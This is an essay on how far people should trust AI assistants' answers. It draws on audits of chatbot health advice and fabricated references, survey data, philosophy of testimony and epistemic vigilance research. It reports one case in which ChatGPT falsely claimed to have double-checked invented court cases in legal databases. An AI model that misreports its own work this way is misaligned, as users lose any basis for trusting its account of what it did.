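# Calibrated Vigilance toward AI Testimony: Between Credulity and Distrust

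## What it means to take an AI's word

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot answer questions in ordinary prose, and people now learn from them much of what they once learned from a doctor, a reference book or a web search. The answers are usually, but not always, right. Calibrated vigilance means scrutinising each claim in proportion to how likely it is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do, rather than believing every claim or none. The idea draws on philosophy and psychology. Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so as a reason to believe it, though they dispute whether AI output qualifies. Psychologists use "epistemic vigilance" to mean the mental processes by which people assess communicated information before accepting it.

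A woman on warfarin, a blood thinner, hurts her back and asks an AI assistant whether she can also take ibuprofen. She shouldn't without medical advice, because the combination raises the risk of serious bleeding, but she doesn't know this. She can accept the assistant's answer, reject it, or check it with a pharmacist or the leaflet in the box. Such questions are common. According to Merck Manuals' *More Than 3 in 5 Americans Use AI Tools for Medical Information* (2026), which reports a Harris Poll of 2,057 US adults, 26% ask AI tools about side effects or dosage.

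### How an assistant arrives at an answer

The assistant runs on a large language model, which builds its answer one word or word-fragment at a time. Developers first train the model on an enormous body of text, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well which fragment comes next. Further training, some of it on human ratings of answers, teaches it to respond usefully to questions. When the woman types her question, the model computes a probability for every fragment that could come next, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. Whatever the model has learned about warfarin is in its parameters. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes these as a vast store of information that questions can draw out, though the store contains no page on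 warfarin. Many assistants can also search the web and feed the results to the model, which helps if the search finds the right page and the model uses it correctly.

The model produces both true and false answers by this same procedure. Good grammar, a helpful tone and the usual shape of a drug-interaction answer occur countless times in the training text, so the model reproduces them reliably. The fact about two particular drugs may occur rarely, or in conflicting versions, and when it is missing the model still produces an answer in the usual form. "You can take ibuprofen with warfarin" is as fluent as its negation. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) notes, for example, that invented references have the right format, suit their context and look almost exactly like real ones until someone looks them up.

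Readers tend to take fluency as a sign of competence. Kubsch (2026), in *AI as a Partner in Learning about, Doing, and Engaging with Science*, argues that this makes the AI case distinctive, since confident prose reads as trustworthy whether or not the content is. An experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar partly supports this argument. They gave 477 people false health information from a chatbot and varied how conversational it was. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) reports that people found the more conversational version more credible, even though the false claims included one that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer.

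### Trust, reliance and the two errors

Trust is an attitude, the woman's expectation that the assistant will be right when she depends on it. Reliance is what she does when she acts on the answer or adopts it as her own belief. The assistant is trustworthy if it deserves her expectation on this kind of question. Marchal and colleagues, who work at Google, think trustworthiness requires more than a good record. They want competence that an assistant can demonstrate, claims that others could disprove, and what they call epistemically virtuous behaviour.

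Trust, reliance and trustworthiness can easily occur separately. Someone with no doctor to ask may rely on an answer she only half trusts. KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, found that 19% of people who had used AI for health information gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason. Of those who had used it for physical health, 69% trusted AI tools at least a fair amount to give reliable health information, so about three in ten used it without that much trust. Someone else may trust the assistant and still phone the pharmacist because a wrong answer could lead to a serious bleed. Surveys can measure trust and records of what people do can measure reliance, but assessing trustworthiness requires an audit of the answers.

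A claim is either true or false, and the user in the end either accepts or rejects it. That gives four outcomes.

| | She accepts the claim | She rejects the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **True claim** ("don't combine them") | She avoids ibuprofen | **Error:** she dismisses the warning and takes both |
| **False claim** ("they're safe together") | **Error:** she believes the reassurance and takes both | She asks a pharmacist instead |

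In this example, both errors lead to someone taking the two drugs together, so disbelief is not automatically the safe option, though people often treat it as one. Checking postpones the choice between belief and disbelief rather than adding a fifth outcome. It takes time, but ideally it makes the right choice more likely.

Each of the two errors has a corresponding habit. Overreliance is the habit of accepting claims that the user's evidence or the system's accuracy does not warrant, and underreliance is the habit of rejecting or ignoring claims that deserve acceptance. A single accepted falsehood doesn't prove overreliance, since the user may have had good reason to believe it.

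How many errors each habit produces depends on the assistant. Suppose it answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. A user who accepts everything makes 10 errors and a user who rejects everything makes 90. If the assistant gets only 30 right, accepting everything produces 70 errors and rejecting everything produces 30. (A count like this treats all errors as equally costly, which they plainly aren't.)

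### Two things called calibration

People use the word "calibrated" of the AI and of the user, and the two uses have little to do with each other.

Confidence calibration is a property of the AI. An assistant is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so of a thousand claims it makes with 80% confidence, about 800 should be true. Calibration is different from accuracy. An assistant that gave every claim 60% confidence and was right 60% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but it would be wrong too often to be a good guide to drug interactions.

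Kubsch judges a user's calibration by how she uses the evidence she has, because no user can see the system's true reliability. On his account, a user who accepts a claim that her knowledge gives her no reason to doubt is calibrated, and one who accepts it because it sounded confident is not, whether or not the claim turns out to be true. So a well-calibrated assistant can have a badly calibrated user, who ignores its stated 80% confidence and hears only "yes". A user can also be well calibrated when the assistant is not, if she has learned to discount its overstated confidence.

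### How often assistants are wrong

AI testimony has no single error rate, partly because auditors count different things and partly because the actual rates differ greatly by task and model.

Well-documented questions about a single drug are among the easier ones for a chatbot. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* compared answers from Copilot and Gemini, statement by statement, with specialist fact sheets on 20 cancer drugs. Mean accuracy was 92.7% for Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini. The median was 100% for both, so a minority of the answers contained errors.

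ChatGPT's answers look worse in real health conversations. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examines 15,555 health conversations from December 2022 to February 2026, taken from chat histories donated by 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Another AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the safety of ChatGPT's answers from 1 to 7, and each conversation took the score of its worst answer. Roughly one in five conversations scored 3 or below, which the researchers call high-risk. The share was 8–12% for general health information, 33–40% for questions about symptoms, and 40–48% for questions about managing a condition. The woman on warfarin is asking about her own medication, so her question is one of the riskier kinds.

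But a conversation could be rated high-risk without containing false advice. One of the researchers closely read 128 of the high-risk conversations. In 56 of them, ChatGPT's answers lacked a referral to a professional or played down an urgent problem, and 61 contained incorrect or harmful advice, a category that also included missing safety warnings. Each conversation was rated by its worst answer, which makes a long conversation look riskier than a typical answer within it. A model rated the answers, and no doctor scored the same ones.

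One result, however, suggests that the headline rate may be too low. For 5,657 conversations, the researchers could also show the judge what the user had disclosed in earlier chats. With that information, the judge rated about a quarter of the conversations that had looked safe in isolation as high-risk for that user. The warfarin problem is an example of this, since ibuprofen is reasonable advice for a sore back but not if the person takes warfarin.

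The conversations span models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.2, and newer models were not reliably safer. The high-risk share rose with each main release from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, then fell with GPT-5.2 in India and Nigeria. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella can't fully separate the effect of the model from that of the period in which people used it, so the rise may partly reflect changes in what people asked.

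For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots in late 2024. Physicians who did not know which chatbot had produced which answer judged all 888 answers. They rated 5% of answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet unsafe, compared with 13% from GPT-4o and 13% from Llama. Between 21.6% and 43.2% of each chatbot's answers were "problematic", a wider category that includes missing information. These are older models, so the results are weak evidence about current ones. The doctors' 5–13% is also well below the AI judge's 33–48%, but the questions, scoring and judges all differed, so neither range can be taken as the rate at which medical answers are wrong.

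References are a much harder task, at least for a model without web search. Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages, asked the models to supply it, and searched for every title in four bibliographic indexes. Across all 26 models, 55.4% of responses cited a paper that the searches could not find, compared with 35.3% for the five models released in 2026. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model. Claude Opus 4.8's rate was low partly because it declined 52.1% of the prompts; when it did supply a reference, 21.3% of its responses were fabricated.

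Models often got details wrong even when they cited real papers. When a response named a real paper with a working identifier, it gave the correct journal 97.1% of the time but the correct author list only 51.7% of the time. The typical mistake was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors, so a reader who spot-checks the journal and first author would miss most of these mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest rate of getting every detail right, at 54.6% of its responses, compared with 48.1% for GPT-5.5.

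These numbers come from a demanding test. The prompts required a complete reference, and 50 of the 69 passages had carried a fabricated one in print. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an earlier study by Walters and Wilder, which found that 55% of GPT-3.5's citations and 18% of GPT-4's were fabricated. Walters and Wilder asked for citations on 42 topics from many disciplines, whereas Topaz and colleagues asked for one specific missing reference. The difference between GPT-4's 18% and the 35.3% for 2026 models therefore doesn't show that models have got worse.

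*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (Reuters Institute, 2026) found that 44% of chatbot users trusted news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. The survey did not test the accuracy of the chatbots' answers, so we can't tell from it which group is closer to the truth. Users may have learned from experience that the answers are good, or people who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to start using them.

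### How many people use assistants, and how many check

By June 2026, 51% of US adults used AI chatbots (Pew Research Center, 2026). *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey from that February, found that searching for information was the most common use, reported by 42% of adults. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) found that 34% used them for health information, and 95% of those users considered the information at least somewhat helpful. The 95% figure measures satisfaction, and people who have accepted a false answer without yet finding out will also call it helpful.

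The share of people who say they check AI answers depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the Merck Manuals poll, 90% of people who use AI for medical information said they take steps to check it, though the most common method, talking to a healthcare professional, reached only 41%. F-Secure's *Consumer AI Survey April 2026* (2026) asked how often people check chatbot answers, and only 29.9% said regularly, with 34.6% checking sometimes and 35.5% rarely or never. The two results are compatible, because someone who once asked a pharmacist about one answer can honestly say that she takes steps, and people may well check medical answers more than others. Both sponsors have a commercial interest in the subject, one as a medical publisher and the other as a security company.

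All of this is self-reported, and people tend to overstate habits they think they ought to have. KFF asked a more concrete question of people who had consulted AI about their physical health, and 58% said they had followed up with a doctor or other provider. Some of those visits would have happened anyway. Among adults under 30, 21% had asked AI about their physical health in the past year and had not followed up with a doctor.

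## Whether an AI's statement is testimony, and what would justify believing it

Suppose the assistant tells the woman on warfarin that she shouldn't take ibuprofen, and she believes it, though she has no way to test the claim. Most of what people believe about history, medicine or their friends' lives also depends on what someone told them. Philosophers have long asked what justifies such beliefs, meaning what makes them reasonable to hold rather than merely lucky when true. But they developed their answers for human speakers, and it isn't obvious that any of them applies to a machine.

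### Reasons first, or belief by default

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer is justified in believing a speaker if and only if she meets two conditions. She must have positive reasons to think the testimony reliable, and those reasons must not ultimately rest on more testimony. She must also have no undefeated defeater suggesting that the statement is false or probably false. A defeater is a reason that removes or weakens the justification for a belief, and it is undefeated if she has no good answer to it. The position goes back at least to David Hume in the eighteenth century. On this view, justification by testimony reduces to more basic sources. The hearer perceives the words, remembers that people who said such things usually turned out right, and infers that this statement is probably true.

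Non-reductionists think a hearer doesn't need positive reasons to believe what people tell her. She has a presumptive right to believe it, which only an undefeated defeater takes away. Thomas Reid, a contemporary and critic of Hume, defended this view by comparing testimony with perception. A person can believe there is a chair in front of her without first proving that her eyes work. Reid thought God or nature had equipped people for testimony too, with a tendency to tell the truth, a tendency to believe, and some sense of when to withhold trust. Modern defenders include C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge. Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson add that the hearer must watch for defeaters, so seeing no warning signs doesn't justify belief if she would never notice one.

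Global reductionists require evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Coady objects that nobody could collect it. To confirm what Alice says about medicine, a hearer would have to study medicine herself or ask Bill, in which case she would need a reason to trust Bill. Elizabeth Fricker adds that testimony is too varied for a single estimate of its reliability to be useful, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and often much less reliable about politics.

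Fricker is a local reductionist: she requires only reasons to trust this speaker, on this subject, on this occasion. The usual objection is that even this asks too much, since a three-year-old has no independent evidence that her parents are reliable, yet surely learns from them. Fricker exempts small children and keeps the requirement for adults, although some critics doubt that adults detect falsehood well enough to meet it. Non-reductionists face the opposite objection, that they license gullibility, because their view would let a reader believe an anonymous blogger she knows nothing about, simply because she has no reason to doubt him.

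### The stranger, the notebook and the chatbot

A traveller in a foreign city asks a man on the street where her hotel is, and he tells her it is three blocks down the road. She knows almost nothing about him, but most people would say she may believe him. Non-reductionists can accept this without further argument, but local reductionists have to identify reasons she has for believing him. Tim Kenyon thinks they can, because even a short encounter offers a lot of contextual information. For example, the man may have answered without hesitating and had nothing to gain from misleading her.

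Jennifer Lackey's case, however, suggests that the absence of defeaters, or reasons to doubt testimony, isn't enough to justify believing it. Someone walking home from work sees a group of aliens drop a notebook. It appears to be written in English and describes hungry tigers eating some of the aliens' friends. The reader has no reason to doubt this and no reason to believe it either, and believing it seems irrational.

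A chatbot's answer about warfarin falls somewhere between the two.

| | Stranger giving directions | Aliens' notebook | Chatbot on warfarin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Does she know this source's record? | No | No | A little, from earlier questions |
| Does she know how such sources usually do? | Yes, from years of asking people the way | No | Partly, and it varies greatly by task |
| Does the source have first-hand contact with the subject? | Probably | She can't tell | No, though people who wrote its training text did |
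| Can she ask a follow-up question? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can she hold the source responsible for an error? | Yes | Not in practice | Not the chatbot, perhaps the company |

The resemblance to the notebook is awkward for anyone who follows Reid, because his presumption rests on human nature. The traveller can assume that the man speaks her language the way she does and tends to tell the truth, because people generally do. That reason doesn't apply to aliens or language models, so a non-reductionist who wants to extend the presumptive right to chatbots needs a new argument.

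Still, a chatbot is much less alien than the notebook, because its developers trained it on what people wrote. *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, a 2026 philosophy paper, describes such a system as inheriting "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". On this account, a chatbot's origin in human testimony supports believing it only if the corrections that tie people's claims to the facts survive the training. The paper predicts that the general patterns of a practice will survive better than details such as who said something, where it came from and what counted against it. The references that Topaz and colleagues audited seem to fit this prediction, since models got the journal right far more often than the author list.

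Chatbots also have track records, which the notebook lacks. But Fricker's complaint about testimony in general applies equally to chatbots in general. They describe single drugs much more reliably than they supply references, so the woman needs to know how reliable they are on drug interactions. She can't learn that from her own experience if she has checked only recipes and opening hours. She might learn it from audits, but audits are also testimony, and a strict local reductionist will let her use them only if her reasons for trusting the auditors ultimately rest on something she has observed herself. That is weak support, though it may be no weaker than her support for trusting a pharmacist she has never met.

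Lackey's own position is a hybrid that requires less of the hearer, who needs only enough independent reason to make believing not irrational. But the speaker must also be reliable. The woman's past experience could well meet this weaker standard. Whether she is justified then depends partly on how reliable the assistant is about drug interactions, which she may have no way to find out.

### The argument that an AI cannot testify

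All of this assumes that these principles apply to a chatbot's answers. Many philosophers deny this, and their argument is roughly as follows.

1. To testify is to tell someone that something is so, which takes an intention to inform them.
2. A testifier also vouches for the claim, so that others can hold her responsible if it proves false.
3. An AI system intends nothing, vouches for nothing and cannot bear responsibility.
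4. Therefore an AI system cannot testify.
5. Words that are not testimony can support a belief only as evidence, as a thermometer reading supports a belief about the temperature.
6. Therefore an AI's answer is at most evidence for what it states.

Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, finds the assumptions about intention and responsibility throughout the standard theories, along with a third assumption that a testifier must be someone we can trust in the full sense. Someone we trust in this sense can betray us, whereas a machine can only disappoint us. On intention, he quotes Lackey, who reserves testimonial belief for beliefs we get from persons, with their various desires and motives, and Elizabeth Fricker, who calls automated announcements at railway stations "fake testimony".

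Sparrow and Flenady (2025) make the fullest argument from responsibility in *The Testimony Gap*. They borrow the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that asserting something is an act that commits the speaker to defending the claim and behaving as if it were true. Brandom's example is a two-year-old who walks into a room and announces that the house is on fire. The child doesn't really mean it, because she has no idea that she ought now to grab her favourite toy and run. If assertion is an act for which the speaker must answer, and machines can't answer for their acts, then machines can't assert anything. Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't answer for their acts because responsibility makes sense only for beings we can imagine feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and we recognise these states in faces and bodies. They admit this explanation is controversial, but the argument works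 for anyone who agrees, for whatever reason, that a machine is not a moral agent.

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, reach a similar conclusion with a simpler theory. They think an asserter must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that those who deal with it must be able to sanction it. A model further trained for correctness may meet the first requirement, but in their view it fails the second.

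Sparrow and Flenady go further than the argument above, concluding that a machine's output gives no reason for belief unless some person accepts responsibility for it. This seems too strong. A thermometer on the porch of an abandoned house still gives a passer-by some reason to believe its reading. They could reply that someone once made the thermometer and sold it as accurate, but if such distant responsibility is enough, AI companies have arguably accepted it for their systems' output too.

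The comparison with a thermometer is also imperfect because a thermometer measures one quantity by a mechanism its maker understands, and its error stays about the same from day to day. A language model produces sentences about anything, and its error rate changes with the topic and even the wording of the question. In *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* (2023), Freiman rejected both categories, testimony and instrument reading, and proposed calling what people get from these systems "technology-based beliefs".

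### Replies

People often learn from words that nobody meant for them. Readers of Sylvia Plath's published diaries learn about her life, though she didn't write them to inform the public. Lackey therefore distinguishes speaker testimony, which requires an intention to convey information, from hearer testimony, which requires only that the hearer reasonably takes an act of communication as conveying it. If we set aside her restriction to persons, a chatbot's answer could qualify as hearer testimony.

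Freiman prefers a new category, which he calls AI-testimony. It covers cases where an AI generates a proposition, an algorithm delivers it with no other human directly involved, and the user experiences it much as she would a human's testimony. This excludes a phone reading out a text message from Freiman's brother, because the brother composed it, and a defibrillator that speaks recorded instructions. In his formal definition, a user gains knowledge through AI-testimony if these three conditions hold and the proposition is true. Read literally, this is far too broad, because a user would gain knowledge even from an assistant that picked "don't combine them" at random and happened to be right. Freiman presumably means to describe a way people can gain knowledge from an AI, but then he hasn't explained what justifies them in believing it.

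Whether an AI's statement is called testimony may matter less than the theorists suppose. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, a 2026 thesis, suggests modelling AI systems as if they were human testifiers, without claiming that they testify. It criticises neither the old concept of testimony nor the machines. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, draw on how assertion develops in children and call chatbots "proto-assertors", which do something short of full assertion.

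Other replies accept that a chatbot has no beliefs and vouches for nothing, but deny that this matters for justification. Lackey imagines a creationist teacher, Stella, who follows the textbook and tells her pupils that modern humans evolved from *Homo erectus*. She doesn't believe it, so she doesn't know it, yet her pupils seem to come to know it from her. For vouching, suppose Evelyn overhears your friend assure you that the ice cream shop is open. Your friend gave the assurance only to you, but if Evelyn knows as much about your friend as you do, it is hard to see why her belief would be less justified than yours.

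Both cases show that a hearer can learn without the speaker's belief or promise, though both have a human speaker, and Stella is passing on the work of people who did believe what they wrote. Reliability is the natural alternative basis for the hearer's justification. Testimonial reliabilists hold that a hearer is justified if the processes that produce her belief are reliable, whether these lie in the speaker, the hearer or both. Marchal and colleagues adopt a view of this kind for AI, and don't require a system to understand or intend anything as long as it reliably tracks the truth. Hila (2025), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, thinks chatbots increasingly meet such a standard but still fail internalist ones, which require reasons the believer can access by reflection.

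A speaker's reliability may determine whether a user's belief is a good one, but it can't help her choose whom to believe until she has some evidence of it. Suppose Rebecca tells you that one motorway is jammed and Umar tells you that another is clear. Rebecca is reliable and Umar isn't, but you have no way of knowing this. A reliabilist who thinks justification depends on the speaker's reliability must say that you are justified in believing Rebecca and not Umar, although you have the same grounds for believing each. A user would be in the same position if two AI assistants, only one of them reliable, gave equally fluent answers about warfarin.

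Perhaps the developer can take on the missing responsibility. Several philosophers treat a chatbot as a proxy that speaks for its owner, as a spokesman speaks for a firm. Löhr (2025) objects in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* that commitments in speech hold between particular speakers, so transferring them to the owner doesn't close the responsibility gap. He concludes that either these machines don't really speak or we must broaden what we mean by responsibility. Freiman points to the practical problem of "many hands", where so many people contribute to an AI's output that it is hard to say who is responsible for a given sentence.

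Courts have been less troubled by this. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany held a medical practice liable for what its website chatbot told consumers, rejecting the defence that the chatbot was a third party. Live Science's *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* reports that a Munich court has ruled, subject to appeal, that Google can be liable for false claims in its AI summaries. English law is similar, since an AI system is not a legal person and, as New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) explains, claimants have to pursue the developers, operators or companies that deploy it.

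Liability gives a clinic a motive to check what its chatbot tells patients, and a patient who knows this has some reason to think the chatbot reliable. Reductionists require this kind of positive reason for believing testimony, so the appeal to responsibility, when it works, seems to work by providing evidence of reliability. The appeal is weaker for a general assistant than for a clinic's own chatbot. Live Science notes that OpenAI's terms in 2023 placed responsibility solely on the user.

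C. Thi Nguyen argues that we can trust objects as well as people, because one kind of trust is an unquestioning attitude, a disposition not to deliberate about something while depending on it. People trust staircases this way every day. So a machine can be an object of at least one ordinary kind of trust. Magnus argues in *On trusting chatbots* that we shouldn't take this attitude toward chatbots, because we should believe what they produce only after reflection, which an unquestioning attitude rules out. Unquestioning trust in a staircase is also easier to justify, because a staircase behaves the same way every time.

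### Magnus on judging a source that has no author

Magnus doubts that chatbots give us enough information to judge by reflection whether to believe them. He considers five strategies that people use to assess unfamiliar claims online and argues that each one fails when applied to chatbots.

People deciding whether to believe a claim first consider whether its source has authority, as an established source does and a shady one doesn't. Magnus thinks a chatbot can't have authority, because it models discourse rather than the things discourse is about. His example is two lawyers who were fined in 2023 for citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. One of them had asked whether the cases were real, and ChatGPT replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it had no means of consulting.

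Style is normally a clue as well. Someone who writes like a physicist usually knows some physics, but a language model can produce the same prose without that knowledge. A claim's implausibility can show that it is false. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about the "James–Rudner–Douglas thesis", it said the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis, which the name alone shows is wrong. But plausibility is much weaker evidence that an answer is right, since a chatbot doesn't indicate whether it is reporting or guessing.

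A more careful reader might test the source on something she already knows. (Magnus calls this "calibration", which is different from calibrating an AI's confidence or a user's scrutiny.) This works well with a human expert, whose knowledge is unlikely to end exactly where the reader's does. But ChatGPT could be good on the well-known argument from inductive risk and flatly wrong on the closely related James–Rudner–Douglas thesis. The problem seems to extend beyond obscure philosophy. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found high-risk answers far more often when people asked about managing a condition, so a woman who tested the assistant on general health questions would overestimate the quality of its advice on her own medication.

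The last strategy is to ask several sources. Magnus thinks consulting several chatbots is little better than consulting one, and someone who will consult traditional sources anyway has no obvious need for the chatbot.

Magnus tested ChatGPT 3.5, up to the end of 2023, and was concerned with a model answering from its training alone. He remarks that proper citation requires ordinary database queries. An assistant that searches the web does something close to this, which changes how some of his strategies apply. If the assistant links to an anticoagulation clinic's page, the woman can rely on the clinic's authority rather than the assistant's. She also has a reason to use the chatbot, since it found the page in a few seconds. This works only if she opens the page and it supports the claim, which a citation doesn't guarantee.

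Asking several sources gets easier too, though they may be less independent than they seem. Marchal and colleagues cite an estimate that AI wrote all or part of about 9% of newly published US news articles, so two pages that agree may both have gotten the claim from a language model. Search doesn't improve the strategies that rely on judging the assistant's own words. The assistant's summary of the clinic's page will be just as fluent if it is wrong, and its success on one topic is still weak evidence that it will be right about the next.

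I find the claim that chatbots model only discourse the weakest part of the case.

Magnus discusses an experiment in which Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model only on transcripts of the board game Othello and found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. He answers that a chatbot trained on everything would have, at best, a virtual model of the game inside its model of discourse. He may be right, but a model learned from text can still match the facts, and audits can measure how often it does. Magnus says that his survey doesn't prove chatbots untrustworthy. He advises against trusting them without a reason that one can explain clearly, which is close to local reductionism for machines.

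### What each view asks of the user

| View | What the woman needs in order to believe the warning |
| --- | --- |
| Local reductionism | Independent reasons to think the assistant reliable on drug interactions, and no undefeated defeater |
| Non-reductionism, if it extends to machines | No undefeated defeater |
| Lackey's hybrid view | Enough reason that believing isn't irrational, no undefeated defeater, and an assistant that is in fact reliable |
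| Reliabilism | A reliable process behind her belief, whether or not she can tell |
| Sparrow and Flenady | A person or organisation that accepts responsibility for the answer |

Reductionists and non-reductionists will mostly agree about a user who knows how assistants perform on her kind of question. If assistants are nearly always right, she has a positive reason to believe and no defeater. If she asks for a reference and knows that half of such references don't exist, that knowledge is a defeater. A general notice that AI can make mistakes is not a defeater, at least as the principle defines one, because an error rate of one in twenty gives her no reason to think that this particular claim is probably false.

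Reductionists and non-reductionists still disagree about what a user should do when she doesn't know whether an AI is reliable. Reductionists say she should withhold belief until she finds some reason to believe it, while non-reductionists say she can believe it without first finding one. Most users are in her position, since few people have seen an audit of how chatbots answer questions about drug interactions. The reductionist default looks better for AI, even to someone who prefers the non-reductionist one for people, because Reid's assumptions about human nature don't apply to AI and the style of an AI's answer doesn't indicate whether it is true.

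Whether the answer counts as testimony matters less, though it affects whom she can blame. Someone persuaded by Sparrow and Flenady would have a reason to ask a pharmacist, who is responsible for his advice. But if the answer is only evidence, she still has to find out how strong it is, which again means finding out how often such answers are right. Neither the reductionist nor the non-reductionist principle accounts for the harm a mistake could do. Both set the same standard for a question about warfarin as for one about an actor's age, although a wrong answer about warfarin could put her in hospital.

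## Epistemic vigilance, and what it can check when the speaker is an AI

Reductionists and non-reductionists agree that the woman on warfarin shouldn't believe the assistant if she has an unanswered reason to doubt it. This rule protects her only if she notices such reasons, and whether people notice them is a psychological question. In *Epistemic Vigilance*, Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) argue that humans have a set of mental mechanisms for noticing them. They think these mechanisms evolved, when all speakers were human, because people depend heavily on what others tell them and others sometimes mislead them.

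### Why communication needs vigilant hearers

Sperber and colleagues think speakers' own interests are a bigger danger to hearers than honest mistakes. Other people are mistaken about as often as we are, and they know things we don't, so believing everyone might be a good policy if honest mistakes were the only danger. But a speaker talks to have some effect on the hearer, who wants to learn something true and relevant, and the words most likely to have that effect may be false. For example, a man selling a car with a bad gearbox does better if the buyer thinks the gearbox is fine.

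If hearers believed everything, speakers would gain by misleading them whenever their interests diverged. Listening would then do hearers more harm than good, so they would stop, and speakers would have no reason to go on talking. Since people still talk and listen, Sperber and colleagues infer that hearers adjust their trust well enough for both sides to gain on average, and that the abilities to communicate and to be vigilant evolved together. This inference is indirect, and they present it as a framework for research rather than a finished proof.

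It also only partly fits AI. The assistant isn't trying to get the woman to take ibuprofen, so the danger to her is mostly error rather than deceit. But language models invent references, which shows that we can't assume, as we might with other people, that they are mistaken no more often than we are.

Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues contrast it with blind trust and compare it to walking down a crowded street. Walkers trust one another not to collide, largely because everyone watches where others are going and looks out for anyone absent-minded or aggressive. They usually do this without noticing, and it doesn't spoil the walk. They become more attentive when someone lurches towards them.

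The analogy is a reply to the view, common among philosophers and some psychologists, that people trust by default and scrutinise only when circumstances call for it. Sperber and colleagues point out that someone who wasn't already monitoring what she heard couldn't recognise those circumstances. On their account, hearing a sentence starts two processes at once. In one, the listener works out what the speaker means, provisionally treating it as worth believing. In the other, she looks for reasons to doubt it.

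### Judging the speaker and judging the claim

Source vigilance means assessing the speaker. A reliable speaker has to know the facts and be willing to share them, and both conditions vary with the topic and the occasion. Joan, for example, may be a good guide to Japanese prints except when she is selling one. Keeping track of this for everyone is hard, so people also rely on general impressions, which they form very quickly. Willis and Todorov showed people photographs of faces for a tenth of a second, and the resulting trustworthiness ratings correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit. This shows how readily people look for signs of trustworthiness, but it is not evidence that those signs are reliable.

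Children show some epistemic vigilance early. Three-year-olds prefer informants who have been accurate before and who seem kind, and four-year-olds can predict that a dishonest informant will tell them something false.

Content vigilance means assessing the claim itself. A few claims can be judged without knowing whether the speaker is reliable. A valid proof is convincing whoever presents it, and a man who says "I am mute" refutes himself. Otherwise the hearer has to compare the claim with what she already believes. She can't search through all her beliefs each time, so Sperber and colleagues propose that she uses the ones she has already recalled to understand the sentence. This takes little extra effort, but it tests the claim against only a small part of what she believes.

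When a claim conflicts with what the hearer already believes, she has to reject the claim or revise her beliefs. If a drunk in the street says there is a white elephant round the corner, she dismisses the claim. If Gil looks about 22 and says he is 29, she corrects her guess, since Gil should know his own age. The choice is harder when a source she trusts contradicts a belief she is sure of, and she has to stop and think about which to give up.

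A speaker who expects resistance can offer an argument instead of asking for trust. In one of their examples, Barbara thinks Steve has a new girlfriend but expects Andy to disagree, so she only remarks that Steve has been going to New York a lot lately. Andy can easily accept that, and once he does, a new girlfriend seems much more likely to him. Barbara has overcome his doubts by adding to the beliefs he checks her claim against.

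### Do people believe first and doubt later?

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues hold that people automatically believe whatever they understand, and can reject it only afterwards and with effort. If so, vigilance begins only after a person already believes a claim, and someone tired or busy may never check it.

In their best-known experiment, from 1990, participants tried to learn invented Hopi words from sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word TRUE or FALSE. On some trials, participants also had to identify a musical tone that sounded just after the verdict, which interfered with taking the verdict in. In a later test, they tended to remember the false sentences from those trials as true. *On the Automaticity and Ethics of Belief* (Peters, 2017) describes a second experiment, which used crime reports with the false statements printed in red. Participants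 who had to search for digits while they read recommended longer prison sentences when the false statements made the crime look worse, although the red print was a signal to disregard those statements.

However, participants in the first experiment had no reason to care what a Monishna is not. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) compared statements of this kind with statements whose falsity is informative. (In an example from Sperber and colleagues, learning that "Patrick is a good father" is false tells you a good deal about Patrick.) Interrupting people made them worse at remembering that a statement was false, but only when its falsity was uninformative. In another experiment, people recognised a word such as "optimist" faster after a statement implying it if they knew the statement was true than if they had been told nothing about its truth. People can apparently understand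 a statement without deciding whether it is true.

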